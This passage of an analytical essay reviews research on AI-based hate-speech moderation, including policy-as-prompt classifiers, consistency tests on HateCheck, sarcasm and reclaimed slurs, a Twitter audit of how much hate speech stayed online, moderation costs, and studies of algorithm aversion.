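OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download, to apply written rules. Each model takes a policy supplied by the developer and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. The simplest output is a 1 or a 0. The developer can also ask for the number of the rule that the content breaks, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale.

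If Meta had moderated the Kenyan comment this way, its policy might have defined a slur and given "tugeges" as an example, and the model would probably have returned a 1. Someone would still have had to notice that Kenyans had also come to use the word for blindly loyal voters. Meta could then have added a sentence allowing that use and run the comment again the same day, without retraining the model. It would also have had to decide whether to include the post that the comment was answering, because the model has only the text it receives.

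The guide suggests keeping a policy to between 400 and 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 words. Real policies are much longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 26,298 words in Meta's, so whoever writes the prompt has to decide what to leave out. The guide also tells developers to avoid words such as "generally" and to send ambiguous cases to a person. This is sensible, but the debatable cases that Hart described will still arise under a policy without hedges.

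Human labels are still part of the process. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements about whether content broke a policy. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and that the reasoning model is slow and expensive. In some areas, the company therefore uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and sends only that content to the reasoning model.

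OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models had to apply several policies to each text. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got every policy right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. The report also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy, so a rationale that cites the correct rule is weak evidence that the rule produced the verdict.

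Developers do not have to write their own policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies written as prompts, and a developer who adopts one unedited lets OpenAI write the rule. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) considers how policy-as-prompt could affect communities that govern themselves.

### What happens when the rule changes

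Editing a policy is useful only if the model's decisions change accordingly. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested this with two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 500 posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They first asked each model whether to remove or allow each post, without giving it any criteria. Then they supplied a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, or a strict one, which removes slurs and offensive language regardless of intent.

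A short instruction can change a large share of a model's decisions. The permissive policy reversed 51% of Llama's removals and 73% of Mistral's, and the strict policy reversed 48% of Llama's decisions to allow a post and 58% of Mistral's.

Barreto and colleagues overstate the problem when they interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance from the models' earlier training. They counted every post that a model had removed as a conflict with the permissive policy, and every post it had allowed as a conflict with the strict one. But under both policies, a model should remove posts that dehumanise a protected group and allow harmless ones. When they trained Llama further on examples of the strict policy, it reversed at least 75% of its decisions to allow hateful or offensive posts and only 5% of its decisions to allow the rest. This is close to what the strict policy requires, but they count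 it as worse than prompting because the overall reversal rate fell to 21%.

The same definition can also have opposite effects on two models. In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis from June 2026, Dragomir gave seven definitions to Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, both from 2024, and tested the models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences that each test a particular skill. One definition followed an article of Croatia's criminal code on public incitement to violence or hatred. Under it, Llama wrongly flagged 47% of the harmless sentences, its highest rate for any of the seven definitions. Qwen wrongly flagged 21%, its lowest rate, but missed 18% of the hateful sentences.

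Dragomir scored all the runs against the same answer key, so some of Qwen's misses may be correct readings of a narrow law. Llama's behaviour is harder to defend, because a narrower definition should not make more sentences hateful. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) likewise found that changing the definition affected three language models' performance, but not consistently.

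*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, points out that a model may also return different verdicts when it receives the same borderline post and prompt twice. Its alternative system summarises a new post, keeping the most suspicious phrases, and finds the most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases. The system labels the new post by a vote among those that are similar enough, and if there are none, a person reviews it. To change the policy, staff relabel the old cases. In a collection of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, one policy change altered the correct label of 10,000.

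A model can also use rules and past decisions together. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return only a choice, a score or a probability. In one test, the models had to identify which of 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy a sentence broke, if any. Across the tests with written rules, adding similar past cases generally helped Jev pick the right rule, which suggests that the past decisions contained information missing from the written rules. The extra cases often changed how frequently Laya found violations without making it better at telling them from harmless posts.

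### Seven systems without a definition

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, left out the rule to find out what each system treated as hate speech by default. They compared moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, the general language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

The researchers assembled their test sentences from interchangeable parts. A hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call for exclusion or harm. The groups included races, religions, age groups, occupations and people with particular interests, such as animal rights activists. Some names were neutral and others were slurs. The researchers combined the parts in every possible way to produce 958,500 hateful sentences, and added 318,750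 positive and 60,000 neutral ones. Since only the group's name varied within each set of matching sentences, any difference in a system's scores had to come from that name.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", the highest and lowest averages differed by 0.526.

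| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

These scores measure different things. The moderation services return their confidence that a text is prohibited, the general models gave a number because the prompt required one, and Perspective measures toxicity. The cut-offs differ too. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's service flags a text when its score exceeds 0.629, and OpenAI's at about 0.40. If a sentence scored 0.60 with Mistral and 0.45 with OpenAI, only OpenAI's service would flag it. The gap of 0.526 therefore does not show how often the systems would have made different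 decisions.

Differences in scale can hardly explain everything, because Mistral's and OpenAI's services sometimes rank groups of sentences in opposite orders. Mistral's service gave friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan an average score above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's service gave the friendly Klan sentences an average of 0.03 and the hateful sentences 0.417. Mistral's scores for the Klan sentences would make sense under a rule against praising hate groups, but such praise is not an attack on the people it describes.

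Without a definition of hate speech, it is unclear which of the seven systems was most accurate. Meta's policy does not list political outlook as a protected characteristic, so a low score for an insult to "woke people" would be right under that policy but wrong on a forum that bans attacks on any group. Across the seven systems, average scores were highest for groups defined by sexual orientation (0.822) and race (0.786) and lowest for those defined by interests (0.500). Scores also varied least for sexual orientation. One would expect this pattern if the systems mostly agreed about the groups that rules usually protect but differed about which other groups to include.

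The systems also scored sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" differently. For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Both systems may have understood the sentence, since people can disagree about whether a slur is enough to make praise hateful. A platform could settle the question with a written rule.

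The study's best-supported conclusion is that a platform that supplies no definition adopts the standard of whatever system it chooses. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes said that companies decide what people may say in public "without any consistent standard". His complaint is as much about the companies' authority as about their systems' ability. The scores are weak evidence about current systems because developers have replaced the tested models with much stronger ones. The test sentences were also artificial and entirely in English.

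### One rule for every model

Giving every model the same rule removes one reason for them to differ. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and several open models the rules of the social network Bluesky. The models mostly agreed, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, looked for inconsistency within each model. In September 2026 they tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck, giving all four the same instructions. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

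HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates that each have seven versions, which share the same correct label and differ only in the group they name: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Hy4 gave different verdicts to different versions of 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. One statement Hy4 missed was "Women are just so sickening."

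When the models' verdicts differed, so did their explanations. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it described the statement as personal dislike or aimed at an individual, but treated the same words about at least one other group as an attack on a protected group. These explanations may not reveal what caused the verdicts.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not close. One model started to miss more statements about immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. That model apparently followed the definition in leaving out immigrants but not in protecting women.

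The four models are not the strongest of 2026, and two of them showed little or no gap for women, so the gap is not a general limit of language models. The high overall scores may be inflated, because HateCheck has been public since 2021 and the models may have seen its sentences in training.

### Misreading, missing context or taking a side

A model's verdict can differ from the expected one for much the same reasons that annotators disagree with each other. The model may have misread a post that informed people interpret the same way, lacked context that would have changed their reading too, or taken one side of a question that people also disagree on.

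Hy4 clearly misread "Women are just so sickening". The sentence addresses no individual, and Hy4 called it hateful when it was about other groups. Hy4 also missed "I really can't stand women like you", which is less clear because it could come from a quarrel with one woman. But "trans people like you" could also come from a quarrel with one person, and Hy4 treated it as an attack on a group. Whichever label is right, the model applied different standards to the two groups.

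Other errors on HateCheck look more like disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four models were wrong about the same sentence 9.5 times more often than if their errors had been independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse of individuals, which the models often labelled as hate speech but HateCheck does not. The models applied a broader definition than the test does, and many people would accept that definition.

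Language models used to handle quoted hate speech badly. In Dragomir's test, Llama 3-8B correctly classified only 3% to 34% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, depending on the definition used. Both the quotation and the condemnation were in the text, but the model classified the sentences by their hateful words and not by how those words were used. Newer models seem to do much better. A model with a balanced accuracy of 95.3% wrongly flags at most 9.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, while Llama wrongly flagged between 32% and 47%.

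Sarcasm is harder because the literal meaning can be the opposite of the intended one. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) collects 479 entries about Greeks, Jews and immigrants from a Turkish discussion site. One user, writing under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, asked whether these "brothers", tired from the war, shouldn't be allowed to enjoy the sea a little. The annotators labelled this hateful because the sympathy was mocking. Another user, writing under a title about whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, answered that minibus and taxi drivers do, which is sarcastic but harmless.

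GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, both older models, received a definition of hate speech and still caught most of the hateful entries when these were sarcastic, but their precision fell substantially. Smaller models that Metin and Keküllüoğlu had trained on existing Turkish datasets missed more of the sarcastic hate, possibly because they had learned from the labels in those datasets to look for openly hostile wording.

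Precision fell partly because a smaller share of the sarcastic entries were hateful (47%, against 55% of the non-sarcastic ones). If a model caught 90% of hateful entries and wrongly flagged 20% of the others in both groups, its precision would drop from 85% to 80% even though sarcasm gave it no trouble. The remaining errors are probably mostly misreadings. Three annotators labelled the entries independently with an agreement of 0.755 on Krippendorff's alpha, so Turkish readers can usually tell what such an entry means. But two of the three also wrote the paper and would naturally share an understanding of the guidelines, and the definition in the models' prompt was not identical to those guidelines.

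Reclaimed slurs are the hardest of these cases to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) audited eight systems that platforms might use now that Google is retiring Perspective. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The audit tested them on the 300 posts that Black, queer and female annotators had labelled in the earlier study of reclaimed slurs, and compared each system's verdict with the annotators' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

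Kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs combined, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every system. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with definitions added to the prompt. WildGuard, which was built mainly to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

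Adding definitions made GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma more accurate, but made Llama 3.1 and WildChat less accurate. The explanations changed more consistently than the verdicts. After the researchers added the word "reclamatory" to the prompt, it became one of the most distinctive words in the models' explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. The models repeated the definition's vocabulary but did not necessarily use it to distinguish reclamatory posts from derogatory ones.

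Not all of this is misreading. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, which can reverse the answer. The prompt with definitions stated that assumption, but the basic prompt did not. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 were not given the question, so Chance and Chang had to translate their general safety verdicts into "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

The annotators also barely agreed with each other about reclamation, which limits how closely any system could match their majority. A fairer benchmark would be how well one annotator matches the majority of the rest. Some real failures would probably remain, since WildGuard made no distinction among the reclaimed posts and several systems did worse on the n-word than on the other slurs. But all the general models date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit does not show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

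Better models would not fully solve the problem, because a platform often does not know whether an author is Black or gay. Asking users to declare this would be intrusive and easy to abuse. Even when the annotators had this information, they still disagreed about which posts to report.

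## Detecting hate speech in a full day of Twitter posts

Collections such as HateCheck consist largely of hateful or deliberately tricky sentences, but most posts on a platform are neither, so a classifier that does well on such a collection may do badly on a platform. The best evidence on this comes from the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, who labelled representative samples of posts from a single day.

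### How much hate there was, and how much stayed online

The researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They drew another 15,000, favouring tweets that got many likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes. They used the random samples to measure how common hate speech was, and the others to measure how much of it people engaged with.

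In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (0.29%) broke Twitter's rule against hate speech. That rate amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see roughly one hateful tweet every two days.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Users had probably deleted some of the other missing tweets themselves. Tweets that called for violence were just as likely to still be online (48 of 60). By contrast, 56% of scams and 50% of tweets with adult content were gone.

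Twitter does not seem to have focused on the clearest cases either. Of the hateful tweets that only one annotator had originally flagged, 21.3% were no longer online, compared with 20.4% of those that all three had flagged.

### Why rarity defeats automatic removal

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hateful tweets and leaves 95% of the others unflagged. These are good figures, close to those of the newer language models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck. The table shows how such a classifier would perform on ordinary tweets and on a collection in which half are hateful.

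| | 100,000 ordinary tweets | 100,000 tweets, half of them hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 290 | 50,000 |
| Hateful tweets flagged | 276 | 47,500 |
| Other tweets wrongly flagged | 4,986 | 2,500 |
| Precision | 5% | 95% |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns. But on ordinary tweets, automatic removal would delete 18 innocent tweets for every hateful one. To reach 90% precision without missing more hate speech, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 3,300 innocent tweets. This may be possible, since most tweets look nothing like hate speech, but a test score of 95% is far too low.

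One day may not be typical. *A Platform Problem* (Cohen, 2025) reports that hate speech in English on the platform rose by 50% between January 2022 and June 2023. But even if the share of hateful tweets were 50% higher than on the day studied, the classifier's precision would be only about 8%.

Rarity also complicates comparisons between tests. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, measured average precision. This summarises precision across all possible cut-offs and is 100% if every hateful post ranks above every other post. The classifiers averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on datasets made for hate speech research and 9.4% on representative tweets.

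Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful items. That share was 0.7% for the tweets in *HateDay*, which used a broader definition of hate speech than Twitter's, and 77% for the HateCheck templates that Wang and Song compared across seven groups. An average precision of 9.4% is therefore about 13 times what a random ranking would achieve, but too low for automatic removal.

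### What the classifiers got wrong

In the audit, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five popular open classifiers for each language, along with GPT-5.1 and Google's Perspective API. No classifier had a cut-off that gave both high precision and high recall. Perspective had the highest average precision in all eight languages, but its performance varied widely.

| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Perspective's average precision |
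|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% |
| German | 74 | 12% |
| English | 58 | 11% |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% |

Perspective did far worse in Turkish than in Portuguese, probably because it does not support Turkish. Rarity does not explain the differences between languages, since hateful tweets were nearly five times as common in Turkish as in Portuguese. Disagreement doesn't explain them either, since annotators agreed most in Turkish and least in Spanish. With so few hateful tweets per language, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

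GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision, perhaps partly because of its prompt. The annotators' definition required a tweet to incite violence against a protected group or attack it directly, whereas the prompt also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. If GPT-5.1 flagged a mildly disparaging tweet, it was following its instructions, but the audit would still have counted an error. The prompt also included no labelled examples and asked for only a 1 or a 0. OpenAI has since released stronger models, one of which might do considerably better with Twitter's actual policy.

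The broader definition in *HateDay* also covered attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin". 1.0% of German tweets were hateful under this definition, four times the share in the audit.

To see what misled the classifiers, the researchers examined the non-hateful tweets among the top 0.5% of scores. On average, 38% of the tweets in this top group were offensive but not hateful. There were too few hateful tweets to fill the group, so about 40% of it would be non-hateful even with a perfect ranking. But a perfect ranking would put the hateful tweets first, while the classifiers often placed more merely offensive ones than hateful ones at the very top.

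Some of the other mistakes involved quotation, as with a tweet in *HateDay* that asked whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Other misjudged tweets, such as "emigration is a catastrophy", would have been hateful with a few letters changed. A person would usually get these right, but the reply "illegal migrants, they say it themselves" might puzzle a human moderator too, unless she could see the tweet it answered.

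### Separating rarity from disagreement

The classifiers' scores are much more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Moderators who read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets out of 100,000 would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones, whereas 3,200 tweets chosen at random would contain about nine. Moderators would still read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, which is tedious, but if the platform removed all 3,200 automatically, about 21 of every 22 removals would be wrong.

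With a cut-off at the top 3.2%, a classifier misses half of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags about 3% of the others, so its precision is 4.5%. With the same error rates on a collection that was half hateful, its precision would be 94%. The rarity of hate speech therefore accounts for nearly all of that difference, although a real half-hateful collection would probably contain more borderline posts and so produce more errors. Rarity does not explain the missed half, because recall does not depend on how common hate speech is.

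Disagreement among annotators may account for some of the misses. The audit reports how many of the three annotators had originally flagged each of 423 hateful tweets:

- 169 tweets had one flag
- 151 had two
- 103 had three

The average annotator had therefore missed 39% of these tweets. The final labels for the 169 tweets with a single flag came from discussion among the annotators or from Tonneau's review, not from a majority. Another reviewer might have read the policy differently and rejected some of these labels, and a classifier that missed those tweets would then have been right. *HateDay* also found that tweets its annotators had disagreed about made up a larger share of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed than of all hateful tweets.

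But the 39% does not measure subjectivity. People who read thousands of mostly harmless tweets overlook things, and where Tonneau corrected such a mistake, the classifier should have caught the tweet. Some of the classifiers' misses also have a technical explanation. According to *HateDay*, attacks on political groups made up a larger share of the misses than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and research datasets contain relatively few such attacks. Classifiers did better where the targets in the datasets resembled those on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. The number of labelled posts available made no clear difference.

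There are many false alarms for each correct flag mostly because hate speech is rare. The misses come from some mixture of disagreement over labels and weak classifiers. How much each contributes cannot be determined from the audit unless the same annotators label the same posts more than once.

### What more reviewers could prevent

In the review queue that Tonneau and colleagues simulated, a tweet's place depended on how hateful it seemed and how many likes, replies and shares it had received in its first ten minutes:

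priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + early engagement)

Three moderators reviewed each tweet, and each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour. One moderator's eight-hour shift therefore produced the equivalent of about 267 fully reviewed tweets.

The researchers used engagement to measure people's exposure to hate speech. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of the engagement. Moderators could therefore prevent most exposure without finding most of the hateful tweets.

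Twitter's 2023 filing under the European Union's Digital Services Act gives moderator numbers for six of the languages. The researchers assumed that 31% of these moderators dealt with hate speech, matching hate speech's share of manual moderation decisions. These staff would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate speech on average. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

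Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or some $66 million a year. Doing so in all eight languages would cost 7.9%. Finding 80% of hateful tweets regardless of engagement would cost 8.2% of revenue for English and 16.6% for all eight languages. For comparison, the maximum fine is 6% of global turnover under the Digital Services Act and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act.

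Some of the assumptions make these cost estimates too high. Large platforms often use one reviewer per tweet, which would cut the cost for English to 0.4% of revenue. Twitter also has private data, such as users' reports and posting histories, that could improve the ranking.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they see, but a majority of the annotators had flagged only 60% of the 423 hateful tweets. If moderators did no better, and the tweets they missed attracted typical engagement, a system designed to prevent 80% of exposure would prevent about 48%. Moderators could recognise more hateful tweets with better training and access to the rest of the thread.

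The simulation also uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure how much exposure removing them would prevent. In practice, that engagement has already happened by the time the system can use it. The estimate therefore depends on later engagement following the same pattern, and a tweet that starts to spread after an hour could escape review. The estimates are also imprecise because the samples contain so few hateful tweets. For German, preventing 80% of exposure would cost about $21 million, with a 95% confidence interval from $8 million to $30 million.

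A platform that wanted to copy the system would need another classifier, because Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for researchers who relied on Perspective.

### Resources or technical limits

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that technical constraints alone cannot explain why so much hate speech stays online, and that the way platforms allocate resources is also responsible. The fact that violent tweets stayed online supports this conclusion. So does an investigation by ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL reported 225 strongly antisemitic tweets directly to Twitter, so Twitter didn't need a classifier to find them, but it removed only 11.

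The higher removal rates for scams and adult content are weaker evidence, because they do not prove that Twitter could have found hate speech as easily. Most of the difference came from Twitter suspending whole accounts, and a platform can often recognise a spam account by its behaviour, without interpreting its posts. When the researchers adjusted for user characteristics and signs of automation, the gap between these categories and neutral tweets shrank by about a quarter but remained large.

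The company has since changed its owner, its name and its tools. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes machine learning models, simpler rules and large language models used together, and X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes moderators reviewing posts that automated systems have flagged. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it would review reported hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, though faster review does not guarantee correct decisions. In October, Ofcom announced that X's figures met this target, but that it still had concerns about how effectively X was taking down illegal content.

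Platforms also dispute some reports from specialists. In late 2025, organisations with expertise in illegal hate speech sent notices to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube as part of a monitoring exercise. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every platform except X treated a significant share of the cases as disputed or as errors. Many of the errors seem to have occurred because the organisations used the wrong reporting channel, so the result does not show how often the organisations and platforms disagreed about the law.

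The audit makes a good case that Twitter could have removed much more of the clearest hate speech by paying more people to review the tweets its classifiers ranked highest. The case is weaker for the 169 tweets that only one of three annotators flagged. More moderators could review such tweets, but Twitter would still have to decide what its rule required when they disagreed.

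## Why people distrust machines with judgements they see as subjective

Users might still reject moderation decisions even if platforms had better classifiers and more moderators. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm does at least as well. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Distrust of automated moderation is probably mostly of the softer kind, because few users have seen figures on the accuracy of a platform's classifiers or human moderators.

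### Dating advice and stock prices

The best-known research on trust in machines for subjective tasks comes from marketing. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and based more on personal opinion or intuition.

In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026), participants rated how subjective or objective they found tasks such as hiring, investing in stocks and playing the piano, and how much they trusted a qualified human and an algorithm with each. On average they trusted humans more, but they preferred algorithms for weather forecasts, data analysis, directions and stock market predictions.

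Castelo and colleagues then ran four advertisements on Facebook, which offered either dating advice or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. These are the shares of people who clicked:

| | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dating advice | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Financial advice | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The human dating adviser got about four times as many clicks as the algorithm, while the researchers found no real difference for financial advice. But people may click out of curiosity as much as trust, and dating differs from finance in more ways than objectivity. Someone looking for dating advice may want to hear from a person who has been in love.

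A better test keeps the task the same and changes only how people think about it. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another pair of Facebook advertisements, both for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that added that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date".

In a further experiment, an algorithm predicted the future value of a stock index. Castelo and colleagues told some participants that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm measured 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among participants who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

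These results are good evidence that people trust machines less when a task seems to call for intuition, but weaker evidence about contested categories such as hate speech. A stock index prediction has a correct answer that everyone will eventually know, even if traders act on their feelings. The researchers' definition of "subjective" also combines intuition, opinion and openness to interpretation, and the experiments do not show which of these lowers people's trust.

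Later work has not always found this pattern. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little algorithm aversion in either finance or dating.

### Weather forecasts and court judgments

How objective a task seems also does not explain some large differences in what people will let a machine do. In March 2025, Michel and Siegrist asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland about 17 tasks. Participants rated how objective each task was, how risky errors would be, and how much of the work AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI).

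| Task | Objectivity | Risk | Preferred share of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a weather forecast | 63 | 41 | 62 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 65 | 72 | 33 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Selecting a candidate for a job | 52 | 53 | 26 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 63 | 71 | 22 |

Across the 17 tasks, participants wanted more AI in those they rated as more objective and less in those they rated as riskier. The two ratings together accounted for half of the variation in how much AI they wanted. Participants rated a court judgment exactly as objective as a weather forecast, but they wanted less AI in court judgments than in any other task, including composing a song, which they rated the most subjective.

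Moderation was not on the list, but it resembles a court judgment because in both, somebody applies a rule to what a person has done and may impose a penalty. Some of the reluctance to let machines moderate may therefore have little to do with subjectivity. However, few people rejected AI entirely, and only 24% wanted none in court judgments.

### When users learn who moderated a post

Experiments on moderation have produced mixed results. For *When AI moderates online content* (2022), the communication researchers Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar recruited 676 people and told them they were helping to test a moderation system. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw a post that the system had either flagged or left alone. The researchers tested 18 combinations, varying the decision, its supposed source (AI, a human or both), and whether participants got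 an explanation, a chance to contribute or neither.

On average, people trusted the AI as much as the human. The researchers explain this by machine heuristics, mental shortcuts that people use when they learn that a machine made a decision. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) defines a positive heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and a negative one, that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. The label "AI" raises trust among people who think of the positive heuristic and lowers it among those who think of the negative one. The average difference can therefore be zero even when people react strongly in opposite directions.

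People also trusted the AI more when they could add their own terms to the list of words used to classify posts. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that these participants trusted it as much as a human editor. The researchers attribute this to a greater sense of agency.

The heuristic people apply depends partly on who they are. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports that people who distrust others trusted AI moderation more, apparently because they consider machines accurate and free of ideological bias. Conservatives also trusted it more, which the researchers suggest may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced users of information technology trusted it less because they believed that machines miss the nuances of language. These differences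 are a poor guide to whether a system deserves trust, since a person's distrust of others is not evidence about a classifier's error rate.

The clarity of the post may matter more than these averages suggest. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, built a working imitation of a social media site for sharing pictures of food. Nearly 400 people used it for two days, believing they were testing a new platform, and came across a moderated comment that was either clearly or ambiguously harassing. The site attributed the moderation to other users or to AI, or did not identify the moderator.

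Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that participants trusted a moderation decision less, and saw less accountability in the system, when AI had made the decision, especially if the comment was ambiguous. When the comment was clearly harassing, they trusted every type of moderator about equally. They doubted the AI's verdict on ambiguous comments even though they thought its moderation was as fair and objective as that of other moderators.

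Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, found no difference in trust between human and AI moderators of hate speech. This fits the results for clear harassment, but the study may have missed a modest difference or averaged out opposite reactions among its participants.

### Belief or dislike

Antoniou offers a useful model of why people's reactions might depend on how clear a case is. In the model, an evaluator sees an answer, learns whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and has to estimate how good it is. Aversion to the algorithm has two parts:

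aversion = *w* × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of the algorithm − dislike of the human)

The weight *w* is the share of the evaluator's estimate that rests on beliefs about the source. If *p* is the precision of those beliefs, meaning how certain they are, and *s* is the precision of what the evaluator can tell from the answer itself, then:

*w* = *p* / (*p* + *s*)

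When the answer is hard to assess, *s* is small and *w* is close to 1. When anyone can see whether the answer is good, *w* is close to 0, and the evaluator's general opinion of algorithms hardly matters, even though their dislike of algorithms is the same in both situations.

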